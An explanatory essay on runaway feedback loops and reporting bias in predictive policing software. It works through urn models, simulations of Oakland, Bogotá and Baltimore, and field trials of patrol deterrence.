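Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to two areas, A and B, and one patrol a day. They modelled it with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for A and blue for B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the area of that colour. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, but they learn nothing about the other area that day.

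Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and an urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Patrols are divided in proportion to the balls, and each crime they find adds another ball. An area with 60% of the balls gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new balls, so nothing pulls the split towards 50%. Chance finds in the first weeks shift the split one way or the other, but it settles as balls accumulate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with hundreds of balls, mostly red, it stays mostly red.

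Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Each ball has the same chance of being drawn, so blue balls multiply slightly faster than red ones. The areas behave like two savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest: given long enough, the second holds nearly all the money. In symbols, if p is A's share of N balls and λ_A and λ_B are the two discovery rates, the expected daily change in p is roughly

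p(1 − p)(λ_A − λ_B)/N

This is negative whenever λ_A is smaller than λ_B, however small the difference. Every patrol therefore ends up in B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to three regions of Oakland, using the counts of recorded drug incidents (609, 379 and 7) as the starting balls and estimated daily drug use (3.69, 2.82 and 2.36) as the discovery rates. They compared the region with the most recorded incidents with the second-highest region, and then with the randomly chosen one. If patrols were allocated in proportion to drug use, the highest region would receive 56.7% of them in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. In the urn model, its share tends towards 100% in both.

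These proofs describe the urn's long-run state, which can take a very long time to reach. For the two busiest regions, if the daily patrol discovers incidents at exactly the expected rate, the busiest region's share of patrols starts at 62%, reaches 75% after about eight years and takes some 770 years to reach 90%, because the accumulated records dilute each new one. PredPol's program, however, used only the past 365 days of records. If the urn also discards balls after a year, the share reaches 90% in about four years. A program that uses only recent records is therefore much more prone to this kind of runaway feedback.

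PredPol also assigns patrols differently from the urn model. It flags the cells with the highest predicted rates, whereas the urn model divides patrols in proportion to past records. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, its allocations fluctuated widely instead of moving smoothly towards one region.

### Adding residents' reports

The urn changes a great deal once residents report crimes too, because those records arrive from both areas every day, wherever the patrol is. Suppose residents report incidents at the same rate as a patrol would discover them, and that both kinds of record count equally. Area A then gains λ_A reports a day plus, on average, pλ_A discoveries, and B gains λ_B reports plus (1 − p)λ_B discoveries. The split settles when A's share of the new records equals its existing share, p. This gives a special case of the quadratic that Ensign and colleagues use:

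(λ_A − λ_B)p² + 2λ_B p − λ_A = 0

The last column of the table comes from putting the Oakland rates into this equation. Ensign and colleagues do not report these two results.

| Busiest region compared with | Starting share of patrols | Share that matches estimated drug use | Long-run share, discovered incidents only | Long-run share, equal weight on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second busiest region | 61.6% | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
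| Randomly chosen region | 98.9% | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

When reports are included, the busiest region gets 3 to 5 percentage points too many patrols, which is a distortion but not a runaway feedback loop. The reports also remove most of the original skew, lowering the share in the second comparison from 98.9% to 65.9%. This supports the founders' argument about burglary and car theft, but offers less support for drug crime, which residents seldom report. If discoveries counted ten times as much as reports, the long-run share in the first comparison would be about 79%.

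Flagging only the top-ranked area makes the problem even worse. Suppose police always patrol A because it has more records, and they find as many crimes there as residents report. A then produces 2λ_A records a day and B produces λ_B, so A stays on top unless B has more than twice as much crime as A. Police could therefore keep patrolling the area with less crime indefinitely, even if residents of both areas report crime accurately. This may help explain why Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol was still susceptible to runaway feedback after they added reported incidents.

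They also propose correcting the feedback by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the area. If patrols visit A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the program discards nine in ten of the crimes discovered in A and one in ten of those in B. The extra visits to A then give it no advantage, and the urn settles at the true ratio of crime rates. To do this, a department has to know which records came from officers and where those officers were. The PredPol customers that The Markup described sent discovered and reported incidents together in one automatic feed.

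The correction removes only the distortion caused by patrols. It doesn't adjust reported incidents, so the result is right only if residents of both areas report the same share of crimes.

### When victims report unequally

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, dropped that assumption. They simulated crime in Bogotá using victimisation and reporting rates for 19 districts, taken from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police. The researchers generated six years of crimes, deleted the unreported ones and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. The model picked the top 50 one-kilometre-square cells each day for 189 days, and they repeated the whole process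 50 times.

A model trained on every crime, reported or not, gave each district about the right number of hotspots. A model trained only on reported crimes gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hotspots it should have had, and Kennedy 126.1%. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city, 18%, but only 13% of its victims went to the police. In Kennedy, the victimization rate was 13%, and 28% of victims went to the police. Kennedy therefore had 56% more reports per resident, even though Usaquén had 38% more victims per resident. A cell also needed 2.7 times as much crime to be flagged in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy.

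This was a favourable test for the software, since Akpinar and colleagues generated the crimes with the same kind of model they then fitted. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so the problem is in the data. Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hotspots closer to the true number but often picked the wrong cells, because a district-wide rate doesn't indicate where in the district the unreported crimes happened.

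The errors in Bogotá did not correspond to class. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, and Kennedy is working and lower class. The simulation also has no feedback loop, because patrols neither add records nor prevent crimes, so it does not show that the error grows. It does show that reported crime can send police to the wrong places, which weakens the founders' claim about public reports.

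Police can further distort crime data when they decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* gives the example of Kensington, where police accepted most middle-class complaints but tended to reject those from white working-class residents. Racially mixed communities there were less willing to complain. Researchers still have no good way to measure such gaps street by street. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. This can flag unusual records for an audit but, as the paper states, can't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

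### Hotspots from random data

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) came close to testing HRDAG's claim that even representative data would become biased. They simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was riskier than another. Police recorded about 30% of crimes by default and more in cells with a high predicted rate. The feedback loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the cells had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one.

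Chapman and colleagues blame the feedback loop on the choice of model, which assumes that one crime triggers others nearby. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* disputes this on two grounds. The first is that police went only to the ten top-ranked areas, so hotspots would have appeared however similar the areas were. This is a fair concern about any system that flags a fixed number of areas, but it may not apply to this experiment, because in the method Chapman and colleagues describe, crime recording rises gradually with the predicted rate across the whole grid.

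The second objection is stronger. When Chapman and colleagues switched off the extra police recording, the same model correctly treated the random crimes as background, and no hotspots formed. They also saw no split when the extra recording was small relative to the default. So the model alone was not enough to create the loop.

Their rule for extra recording probably also matters a lot. It depends on how many standard deviations a cell's prediction lies above or below the average, so when all the cells are nearly alike, a trivial difference can still give one of them the maximum boost. In the urn with equal reports and equal crime rates, a small lead brings only slightly more patrols, so the urn returns to an even split.

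The amount of crime was also unrealistic. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, whereas the whole Foothill division in the Los Angeles trial had fewer than six a day of the types PredPol forecast. With low crime numbers based on real police data, the loop was weaker, but the predictions also bore little relation to the true crimes.

### The Baltimore simulation

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (February 2026) compares PredPol with the usual alternative, hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. The researchers modeled hot spots policing with kernel density estimation, which smooths past crimes into a map of crime density. They ran one version on the past month of records and another on a year or more.

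They simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019, using Baltimore's real crime records as the true crimes. They ran each method 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without reports from the public. In the settings with public reports, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Crimes that were detected or reported then went into the next day's prediction.

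Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by average police share, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But its advantage shrank over time, and by the last day the long-memory version of hot spots policing was the most accurate in six settings. The table shows how often each method became less fair over time.

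| Method | Patrols became less even across neighbourhoods | Racial gap in police relative to crime grew | Racial gap in police share grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 of 8 settings | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hot spots policing, one month of records | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hot spots policing, a year or more of records | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's fairness also deteriorated faster on most measures. The long-memory version's slower drift is consistent with the urn model, in which new records have less effect when there are already many old ones. Because PredPol deteriorates faster, a 300-day average favors it, and a longer simulation might reverse the ranking.

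The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. It shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. With all crimes, most of the areas it over-policed most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. In some runs the racial gap narrowed for a while because patrols moved from the group that had started with more police to the other.

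"Over-policed" here means that a neighbourhood's share of police exceeded its share of recorded crime. The researchers acknowledge that they treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, an assumption Lum and Isaac dispute. If Baltimore's police had recorded crime more thoroughly in Black neighbourhoods, the extra patrols there would appear justified in the simulation. The simulation also used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so the Bogotá problem could not arise. It gave a single officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, including burglary, which is far too high and strengthens the loop. I trust the comparison between methods more than the size of any effect.

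### What patrols do to crime records

The Baltimore simulation also leaves out deterrence, as do the urn and the Bogotá model. Field studies suggest that this omission matters, though the results are mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in chronic ones. The trial's 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime.

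The most direct evidence on the software comes from Jabri, who found that serious crime fell in the cells that PredPol flagged. The total for each cell and its eight neighbours fell too, so the crime did not simply move next door. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 cells per shift, either because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. PredPol's predictions in that jurisdiction were based partly on those calls, so this part of the data did feed a loop. But the fall in serious crime was about five times as large, so patrols probably prevented more records than they added.

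Traffic incidents may have risen by about 0.8 per 1,000, but the jurisdiction did not use them for predictions. If it had, each patrol would have helped to justify the next, much as Lum and Isaac feared for drug crime. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a department enters into the program.

The feedback loop can also run the other way, which causes a different problem. Akpinar and colleagues point out that if patrols prevent burglaries in a cell, its predicted rate falls, and the program may send the officers elsewhere even though the patrols were working.
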